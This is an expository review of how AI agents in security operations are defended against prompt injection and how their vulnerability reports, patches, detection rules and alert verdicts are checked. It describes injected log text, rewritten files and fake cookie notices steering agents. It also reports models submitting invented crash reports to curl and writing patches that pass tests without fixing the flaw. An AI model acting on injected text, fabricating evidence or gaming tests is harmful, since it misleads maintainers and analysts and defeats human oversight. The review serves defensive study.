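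CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts what such text can affect. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain how it works in *CaMeLoT* (2026). A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a machine's name. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

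If an analyst asks such a system to look up the address in an alert and block it, an injected sentence in the log can't add a step that disables an account, because the plan already exists. The injected sentence could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The policy function can prevent that address from being blocked by rejecting any address that came from untrusted text, but this would also reject the correct address from the same log.

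That strictness reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report a loss of up to 30% for CaMeL and similar designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks with planted prompt injections. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. With policy checks on, each model completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them. The checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished.

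Later designs try to recover the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had rewritten the file. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this, because the user asked the agent to follow the file.

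Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask a person to vouch for the data. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement of the email can replace ten separate approvals. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than an earlier design. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the secured agent works without any human help, while the unprotected agent would need a person to approve its consequential actions.

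Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before it starts. Their program, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against rules about order. They wrote seven rules for a SOC agent, including these:

- The agent must confirm which machine is affected before isolating it.
- It must seek approval before isolating a machine, blocking an address or disabling an account.
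- It must eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens.

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote to break these rules. A simplified CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. The formal version of the approval rule has a gap, because it requires a plan only to request approval before isolating the machine. The sample safe plan isolates the machine on the line after the request, without checking the reply. Unless the approval function itself halts the plan after a refusal, a policy layer still has to confirm that someone agreed.

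Attackers can also influence which branch of a fixed plan an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, retaining up to 57% of the performance of leading models. In tests of what the researchers call branch steering, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to take the attacker's preferred branch from those the plan permitted.

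Branch steering is a serious problem for triage, where the plan usually has a branch that closes the alert. An injected sentence that gets the quarantined model to return "benign" would close the alert without breaking the plan. A SOC should therefore not close an alert based only on text an attacker could have written. The plan could first require a fact from another source, such as an asset database that the attacker can't edit.

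### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

The limits on an action should depend on how easily someone can undo it and how many people or systems it affects. A SOC can list every action its agent could take and ask what would happen if the agent chose the worst plausible target. For "isolate a machine", the worst target might be the server that handles everyone's logins. The policy layer therefore has to check the target as well as the type of action.

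| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Suitable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs, draft a report | Little to undo | One ticket | Allow, with a cap on queries |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Within minutes | One person | Allow up to an hourly cap, with automatic expiry |
| Block an outside address | Within minutes, once someone notices | Everyone who uses it | Exempt essential services and set a short expiry |
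| Isolate a server, disable an administrator's account | Yes, but the outage may do lasting harm | Many people | Require approval |
| Wipe a machine, send data outside | Often not | Varies | Require approval, or provide no such tool |
| Close an alert as harmless | Only if someone looks again | Possibly the whole network | Allow only for selected alert types and review a sample |

Closing an alert is the easiest action to misclassify. It seems easy to reverse because reopening a ticket takes one click, but analysts may never review a dismissed alert again.

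Caps and expiry times firmly limit the damage. If an agent can isolate at most r machines in any hour, and each isolation ends after d hours, it can never have more than r × d machines isolated at once. With a cap of five machines an hour and an expiry of four hours, the limit is 20, even if every decision is wrong. But a real outbreak could infect more than 20 machines, so analysts need a way to raise the cap quickly.

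Expiry can also reconnect an infected machine, so the system should warn an analyst before an isolation ends. A SOC may prefer no expiry when the evidence of infection is strong. Expiry suits blocked addresses better, because attackers often abandon an address and someone harmless may use it later.

For deletions, a delay serves the same purpose as expiry. Abdelwahab recommends slowing down destructive actions, as Railway does with its 48-hour delay, and keeping recoverable ones fast. TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, an opinion article by an executive at the security vendor Mondoo, proposes similar tiers for software updates. An agent could install a routine update on a test system alone, but would need a person's approval to change a production database.

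### When people approve too many requests

Human approval is the usual safeguard for the most dangerous actions, but it works poorly when requests are frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

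According to the software blog Hyrax, Anthropic found that testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in showing that the classifier did better. The classifier also makes errors, so it can't replace a fixed prohibition on the worst actions.

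Other studies also find that people approve too readily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided case by case approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. Letting users write their own rules in advance did not help. Among the study's first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Of the 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 had used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. These studies mostly concern coding and personal assistants. SOC analysts may be more suspicious, but they also handle long queues of mostly harmless cases.

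Many approval prompts give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, notes that prompts often show a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In a SOC, the prompt "Isolate 10.4.2.17?" should also show that the address belongs to the payroll server, that 40 people are using it, and that reconnecting it takes ten minutes. Software should take these facts from the asset database, because a model that has chosen the wrong machine may also describe it wrongly.

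The approval should also apply only to the action shown on the screen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) notes that an approval protects only against the effects described in the request. If the agent changes the target afterwards, the policy layer should require a new approval. The same paper simulated reviewers who became more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Caps, expiry and narrow permissions let a SOC remove most prompts safely, so analysts have time to examine requests such as shutting down a server.

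### Permitted outputs can still be false

Suppose an agent investigates a real intrusion and returns a valid form with the wrong verdict. The verdict is one of the allowed labels, the machine exists, and every listed domain appears in a lookup result. The SOC lets the agent close this type of alert, and the agent is below its hourly cap. The agent meets every constraint, so it closes the alert.

Limiting a model's tools more tightly may replace one error with another. In a second experiment, Uppala gave models requests that none of their permitted tools could satisfy, and this time let them decline to call a tool. With the forbidden tools hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B refrained in only 29% and otherwise called a permitted tool that could not do the job. A triage agent without access to the right logs might similarly search the wrong ones, find nothing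 and report that the machine is clean.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores the form of an output separately from its content because a program can check the form without knowing anything about the case. Checking the content requires a reference, such as a set of past events that a new detection rule should or should not match.

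## Testing outputs that can be checked mechanically

Some outputs in security work can be checked against a reference. A maintainer can test a reported vulnerability by running the program, and software can replay old logs through a new detection rule or look up a record cited in an investigation. A machine can repeat these checks for every output.

### Reproducers

A vulnerability report claims that a program has a flaw an attacker could use. The best mechanical check is to run a reproducer, an input or short script that triggers the fault. The recipient builds the program from its published source on a clean machine, runs it on the reproducer, and looks for the failure the report describes. These test builds usually include a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program as soon as it makes a certain kind of error, such as writing past the end of allotted memory. Without one, the program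 might keep running with corrupted data and show no sign of the error.

The recipient of a vulnerability report has to run the reproducer themselves, because a model can write a convincing account of a crash that never happened. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one such report to curl, the data-transfer tool he leads, which has over twenty billion installations. The function named as the cause did not exist, and the crash, the debugger session and the register contents were all invented.

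A successful run proves that this version of the program fails on this input, but not that an attacker could deliver the input or gain anything from the failure. If a crash requires a malicious configuration file, and anyone who can edit that file already controls the machine, the crash is a bug with no security consequence. A failed run proves even less, because the fault may be in the test.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

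The largest trial of these checks was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in the software. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the competition's scoring in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Teams earned up to 2 points for a reproducer, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for correctly judging whether a code scanner's alert was valid. They could also bundle findings as belonging to the same flaw, which earned up to 7 points if the links were right and lost up to 7 if any was wrong. Points for everything except bundles fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

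A further penalty for inaccuracy was mild. A system lost about 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. But the penalty was enough to move Theori, a security company, from second place to third. Only 31.7% of its patches were accurate.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, so percentages in early press coverage are too low. Its corrected text gives 68% as the share of found flaws that the teams patched, but 43 is 80% of the 54 flaws found and 68% of all 63 planted. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

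Language models contributed a good deal to these results. When the researchers ran only fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, they found 34 of the planted flaws. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 that fuzzing had missed.

The teams also threw away valid reproducers. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run. The organisers ran each reproducer 100 times by default, but systems that tried the one for this flaw only once rejected it. Another flaw needed a sanitizer other than the usual one, and only one team handled it correctly. A maintainer who can't reproduce a report should treat it as unconfirmed, since the flaw may still exist.

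Counting reproducers is also a poor way to count flaws. One system produced more than 1,200 reproducers for a single flaw before it stopped working. In another project, several systems merged five separate memory errors that differed only by line number into one.

### The flood of reports to curl

The curl project received so many worthless AI-written vulnerability reports during 2025 and early 2026 that it ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on 1 February 2026. It also moved submissions from HackerOne to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub was a poor substitute.

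The fabricated reports had nearly stopped by then. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that almost all of them were written with AI. He wrote that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly above the rate before AI. Many more described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Ending the payments may have helped, but maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and dozens of other projects told him they saw the same trend, so better models probably explain much of it.

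Better reports take longer to assess. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that curl was receiving more than one a day by May, and he wrote in his October slides that each takes hours to days of work. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. But the project could not have safely ignored these reports, because its October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one that Stenberg rated high, only the third such rating since 2021.

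Others now make the sender do the first check. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that GitHub now requires a working demonstration of the attack with each submission. If GitHub runs the demonstration, that rule would stop invented crashes but not duplicates, which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, blames on many people running the same tools on the same code. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026 and will reconsider in early 2027.

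### Real flaws and serious flaws

The strongest models now produce mostly real findings. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

The firms had checked only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the more severe ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The confirmed findings also include bugs someone had already reported and bugs a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. Of the 5,087 findings it had reported to maintainers, 629 had been patched.

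A model's rating of how severe a flaw is tends to be less reliable than its finding that the flaw exists. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

The same model did worse on curl. A scan in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work Stenberg and his colleagues accepted only one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. Five findings are too few to estimate a rate, and curl is among the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind. The difference also depends partly on what counts as a confirmed vulnerability, because an outside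 firm can confirm that code behaves as the report describes, but the project decides whether that behaviour breaks a guarantee it made to users.

### Patches

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by the winners of DARPA's competition, describes the usual automatic check of a patch. Software applies the patch, compiles the program, runs the project's own tests and replays the crashing input. If any step fails, the agent receives the error message and tries again, with a limit of three attempts in total.

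*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds the step of undoing the patch and confirming that the crash returns. This rules out unrelated reasons for the crash stopping, such as a change in the test machine. A patch can also stop a crash by deleting the feature that crashed. To check for lost functions, software can list the public functions and options before and after the patch, then run both versions on the same ordinary inputs and compare the results.

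| Check | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the patch and compile | Code that doesn't build | Any change that builds |
| Replay the reproducer | A fault that this input still triggers | A fault that other inputs still trigger |
| Undo the patch and replay | A crash that stopped for another reason | A fix that covers only this input |
| Run the project's tests | Damage to behaviour that the tests cover | Damage to other behaviour |
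| Compare both versions on ordinary inputs | Missing functions and changed results | Changes on inputs that nobody tried |

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes replay-based checks as complete but not sound. A correct patch will pass them, but so may a patch that leaves the flaw reachable by another path.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often this happened on the flaws from DARPA's final. They gave two patching agents the reproducers and crash reports, tested the resulting patches automatically, and had two experts review those that passed. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%). Both agents ran on models from 2025. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

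Some of the rejected patches treated only the symptom, for example by capping the number of iterations instead of fixing an endless loop. Others broke something that no test covered. One stopped a crash in an image library but discoloured the edges of images, and another introduced a memory leak.

A study by the password-manager company 1Password found a much lower success rate on harder flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recent vulnerabilities whose official fixes were complex. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (2026), 26.0% of attempts fixed the flaw without materially changing the program's behaviour, while 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or both. The remaining fifth presumably fixed the flaw but changed something else.

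Wheeler reports that the security company Trail of Bits objected that some prompts required the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits' own review found that 86% of the patches it counted blocked the supplied exploit, but it noted that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. 1Password replied that its first phase had modelled plausible constraints on developers, and accepted that those constraints may have limited the results. The two percentages cover somewhat different sets of patches, but much of the gap between them arises because a patch can block a replayed exploit without being correct.

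Wheeler also cites PatchBench, a 2026 benchmark that guards against memorised fixes and tests more than the original exploit. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent. So the problem extends beyond 1Password's prompts.

Even a correct patch can cause problems, for example when a stricter input check rejects data that another program has always sent. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) puts the testing period for ordinary software packages at two to six weeks. The Mondoo executive's article in TechRadar recommends that an agent rescan the system after a repair and check that the affected service still works. However, a scanner that only reads version numbers would confirm that a new version was installed without testing for the flaw.

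### Detection rules

A detection rule written by a model needs a similar series of tests. The first is parsing, which confirms that the rule follows the grammar of the rule language. The second is to compile it into the SIEM's query language and check that every field it mentions exists in the SIEM. If the rule uses the field "process_name" but the SIEM stores that value as "image", some systems will accept the query and never return a match. This error is easy to miss because a working rule also returns no matches when there is nothing to detect.

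The third test replays recordings of the attack through the rule, which should raise an alert on each. The engineer can also remove the malicious events from a recording and replay the rest. If the rule still fires, it is matching something else, perhaps the name of the test machine. Changing details that an attacker controls, such as a file name, shows how easily someone could evade the rule.

The last test runs the rule over past logs from ordinary days. If the university SOC had replayed a month of traffic before letting the signature create tickets for analysts, it would probably have seen that students used Cloudflare tunnels too. If a rule matches 600 events in 30 days, the SOC can expect about 20 alerts a day and decide whether it has the staff to examine them.

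A rule that passes all four tests works in this SIEM, detects the attacks in these recordings and would have raised a known number of alerts in the past. It may still miss a variant that nobody recorded. The "benign" logs may also contain an unnoticed attack, and narrowing the rule to silence those matches would then make it miss a real intruder. Someone should look at a sample of the matches before excluding them. Deciding how many quiet days are enough to trust a low alert rate requires statistics.

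### Claims about logs

Suppose the AI system's draft in the workstation example states that a signed update program made every connection to the rare domain between 14:00 and 15:00. For this claim to be testable, the draft must include the exact query, fixed start and end times, and the identifiers of the supporting records. A query for "the last hour" could return different records each time someone ran it.

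Software outside the model then re-runs the query and compares the record identifiers cited in the draft with those the SIEM returns. If the SIEM doesn't return a cited record, the model may have invented it, or the SIEM may have deleted it since. The comparison also shows which returned records the draft left out. The software should also check values such as times and process names, since a draft can cite a real record but describe it wrongly.

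Suppose the draft cites records 4411, 4415 and 4420, and the query returns those three and 4432. Record 4432 shows an unsigned program contacting the same domain. The claim is false even though every citation is real, so a check that only looked up the cited records would have passed it.

An empty result needs a second query. If the draft states that no other machine contacted the domain, the software should check that the relevant sensors were sending logs during that hour. Otherwise, machines whose logs never reach the SIEM would appear clean.

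These comparisons confirm that the records exist and that the draft reported everything the query returned. The model may still have run the wrong query, for example by searching for the domain's name when the program connected to its IP address. The query also can't show whether the domain belongs to an update service or whether the alert is harmless.

### Robustness certificates

A test covers the inputs that someone tried. A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, and for classifiers the best-known form is a robustness certificate. It guarantees that no input within a distance ε of the input x would receive a different label:

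f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

One way to obtain such a guarantee uses a limit on how steeply the score can change. If moving one unit changes the score s by at most L, and the threshold is t, then the label can't change within any distance smaller than:

|s(x) − t| / L

For a score of 0.95, a threshold of 0.6 and L = 0.5, this distance is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. For a large neural network, it is difficult to prove a value of L small enough to be useful.

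Certificates suit images fairly well, because a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. Malware authors, however, can make large changes to a file without changing what it does when it runs. They can add megabytes of unused data, compress the program or import functions it never calls, and the new file may be very far from the old one in the detector's features. Conversely, changing one address in a legitimate remote-support tool could connect it to an attacker.

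Some certificates count inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, which suits files better. *RS-Del* (Huang et al., 2023) certified a malware detector at 91% accuracy against any edits of up to 128 bytes. That guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can append a few thousand bytes. If the detector labels a malicious file harmless, a certificate for that file proves that similar files would also be labelled harmless.

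### Machine-checked proofs of code

Claims about a program's behaviour can also be proved. An engineer writes the claim in a formal language, and a person or a model writes a proof that it holds for the code. A proof checker, a fairly small program, then confirms that every step follows. Nobody has to trust the author of the proof, which makes the method attractive for code written by AI.

Some patching tools use a limited version of this. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) describes ExtractFix, which uses a solver to check whether a patched program meets a security constraint. For a buffer overflow, the constraint might be that the write position i is always less than the buffer's length n. The solver searches for values that reach the write with i ≥ n. If it proves that none exist, the patch prevents the overflow on every path that the analysis covers, including those that no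 reproducer tried.

Full proofs used to take an enormous amount of labor. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that the proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of C. As of 2026, AI agents can write long machine-checked proofs in days or weeks. The checker rejects bad attempts automatically, so an agent can fail many times and use up little besides computing time.

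Proofs that take less work to write don't establish any more than before. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and it didn't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. Someone also has to choose the right property to prove, because a login function that refuses everyone satisfies "no unauthorised user gets in".

In a SOC, the policy layer is a good candidate for proof because it is short and its rules are explicit. An engineer could prove that it never isolates a server on the critical list without a recorded approval. The proof would hold for any request the model made, but it wouldn't cover a critical server missing from the list.

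### Who writes the test

Suppose a model writes a detection rule for an attack tool and also writes the events to test it. The rule searches for the name "updater.exe", and the test events contain that name, but the real tool runs under another one. The rule passes the test because the test events contain the same mistake, and then it misses the real tool.

Mierczuk and colleagues found that models writing patches often added fragile guard code that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying flaw. They also had two models grade the patches, and averaged the grades because the models differed systematically in how they judged their own work. In *The History Is the Detector*, all 23 patches passed the test of applying and then undoing the fix, but the results came from the agent's own transcript, and the researchers did not re-run the programs. Nothing suggests that the agent made up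 the results, but a transcript is weak evidence, as the invented debugger session sent to curl shows.

*P2Patch* (2026) tests each accepted patch beyond the original evidence by searching for another way to exploit the same flaw. In 41% of runs across 101 known vulnerabilities, it got past the accepted patches. Feeding those attacks back to the repair agent improved the final patches on separate tests that the agent never saw, with one measure of coverage rising from 0.781 to 0.847.

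A SOC can apply the same principle without a research team. The tests can come from past incidents, recordings of staff simulating an attack, or a project's official fix. Software that the agent can't edit should run the tests, and some of them should stay hidden from the agent. A second model can write extra tests, but if it was trained on similar data, it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

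Deliberately breaking a good output also helps check the test itself. If a detection rule still passes after an engineer deletes its main condition, the test needs more harmless events that only that condition would exclude.

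## Checking alert verdicts that no test can settle

A SOC has no test that can prove an alert harmless, whereas a maintainer can run a reproducer and an engineer can replay old logs through a detection rule. To rule out an attack, the analyst has to explain the activity behind the alert or search widely enough that an attack would probably have turned up.

Analysts complain about needless escalations, but they rarely learn of wrongly dismissed attacks unless someone reviews a sample of closed alerts. A SOC that tunes its AI tool in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it dismiss more alerts.

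### Five ways to investigate the same alerts

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent starts with one alert and has to find all other evidence. They replayed four days of recorded logs containing a multi-stage attack into a working SIEM. The agent could search by rule, machine, time, address or username, and then had to dismiss or escalate the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 were related to the attack.

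The researchers used one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and organised its work in five ways. In the simplest, the model made at most three lookups and answered in one pass. In ReAct, it chose each lookup after reading the previous result. Self-Consistency ran three ReAct investigations and took a majority vote. In Self-Refine, the model criticised and revised its own decision, and in Chain-of-Verification it wrote and answered checking questions before revising.

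The simplest method did best, but it still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Self-Consistency missed 54.2%, and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% despite using more than six times as many tokens as the simplest method.

The five methods often missed different attacks. A SOC that ran all five and escalated any alert flagged by at least one would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks (88%), but would have sent analysts 27% of all alerts. So the evidence for most of these attacks was available, and the methods differed in whether they found it and how they interpreted it.

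### Empty searches

The agents tended to treat a search that returned no records as a sign of safety. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five methods, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without retrieving any records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks.

That is almost exactly the share of attacks in the whole sample, 18.0%. A search result changes the odds of an attack according to this rule:

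odds after = odds before × P(result | attack) / P(result | harmless)

An empty search result is evidence that an alert is harmless only if attacks produce empty results less often than harmless activity does. In ALERT-BENCH, 18.8% of investigations of attack alerts ended in a dismissal with no records, as did 18.3% of investigations of harmless alerts. Because these rates are nearly equal, the dismissals were no safer than closing alerts at random. In a SOC where only 0.01% of alerts are attacks, nearly all such dismissals would be correct, so the agent would look competent even though its searches had contributed nothing.

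The empty searches may not have caused all of these errors, because some attacks may leave few related records and be harder to recognise as a result. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both methods retrieved records, ReAct escalated 79 and the simplest method escalated 85. ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records much more often.

A search can also return nothing because the agent worded it badly. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong queries to commercial data services. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", without an error message. In full runs with twelve models, the models detected such failures in 12% of cases, and in 41% they reported to the user that no matching records existed. Listing the accepted values in the tool's definition cut wrong values from 88 of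 88 attempts to 0 of 89. A SIEM search tool could likewise list its valid fields and values and reject everything else.

A search tool that reports plainly when it finds nothing helps some models more than others. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the passages needed to answer general-knowledge questions from a search index. When the tool reported that it had no reliable results, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4% when it returned irrelevant passages. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they mostly answered from memory. That sometimes works for general knowledge, but a model's memory doesn't include what a particular workstation did this morning, so in a SOC its answer would be a guess based on what such alerts usually turn out to be.

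Warnings in the prompt may not solve this either. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) withheld a decisive record from agents doing office and operations tasks, and the agents still acted in about half the cases. Telling three of the models that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. It seems safer to have software outside the model check whether a dismissal rests only on searches that found nothing.

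### Asking the model to review itself

Self-review did more harm than good in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, repairing 16 and breaking 79. Chain-of-Verification repaired 25 and broke 132.

The two reviews made opposite errors. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised false positives from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly did the reverse, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had.

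Self-review does work on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When the models reviewed their answers, they fixed about 66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, that figure rose to as much as 13.25%. Alert verdicts are more like these harder questions, because the model has no quick way to check whether "benign" is right.

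Reviewing a verdict in a fresh session may help, since the reviewer does not see the reasoning behind it. Song (*Cross-Context Review*, 2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts. A review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But it was not significantly better than a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1%.

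A second review may find more errors if a different model does it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one fresh review by the original model and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. None of these reviewers worked on alerts.

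### AIDA

The traces also showed that agents investigated no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, and four of the five methods retrieved fewer records before dismissals. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Agents should search more before dismissing an alert, because dismissal is the riskier decision.

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to address these problems. It divides the work among three language-model roles and an ordinary program that runs the searches. They share an append-only record of the case, and each round goes as follows:

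1. The Strategist requests up to five searches. The program runs them and records whether each one returned records, returned nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict, cites the records that support it and states its confidence.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that a record contradicts the verdict, or that a specific missing fact could change it.
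4. The Judge weighs both sides against the evidence. It either decides or names the evidence to gather in another round, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. Empty searches alone are not enough for dismissal.

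In one case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack, with 0.95 confidence, because the logins seemed too close together for a person. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that mail programs often reconnect like this. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. A perfect system would have sent 18.0%, so nearly all of the additional alerts were real attacks.

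### Where the improvement came from

The results don't support crediting the debate between the roles. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, correctly removing a false alarm each time. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of an attack, so the Strategist's verdicts alone would have missed the same seven attacks. When the roles ran on GPT-4.1, the Judge also never triggered a second round.

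The researchers also removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Roles | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

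The differences amount to a handful of alerts. Only removing the Judge did statistically significant harm, and in that version the Adversary made the final decision. A SOC mainly worried about missed attacks could reasonably start with the Strategist alone, which uses less than a fifth of the tokens. The full system cost about $0.11 and took 12.7 seconds per alert, so 10,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $1,100.

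Much of the gain probably came from better searching. Only 10 of AIDA's 225 attack investigations included a search that returned nothing, compared with at least 97 for every other method. AIDA also made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

The Strategist's instructions may also have mattered. It was told that a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation, and that the contents of a scanning alert may be the only sign of an attack. This advice fits the sample closely, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker scanning a web server. The researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

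Those 220 alerts also came from only two detection rules, and neither rule fired on anything harmless. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, fewer of each than AIDA. Nobody could have known to build that filter without the labels, and in a real network faulty software also triggers such rules. But the sample is a poor test of whether an agent can tell attacks from harmless events that look similar, because such a simple filter works so well on it. Of the five attack alerts that were not web scans, AIDA missed four, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges.

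A smaller test on another scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, was more encouraging. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337. It missed the other because a search for a web address returned only the original alert. All three roles accepted that as enough, and separate roles can't correct a mistake when none of them has seen the missing evidence.

### Newer models and other designs

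The researchers did not run the five simpler methods on any model newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. They did run AIDA on five open-weight models. Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert subset, but Llama 3.1 8B caught fewer than 10% of the attacks, so AIDA's structure cannot make up for a weak model.

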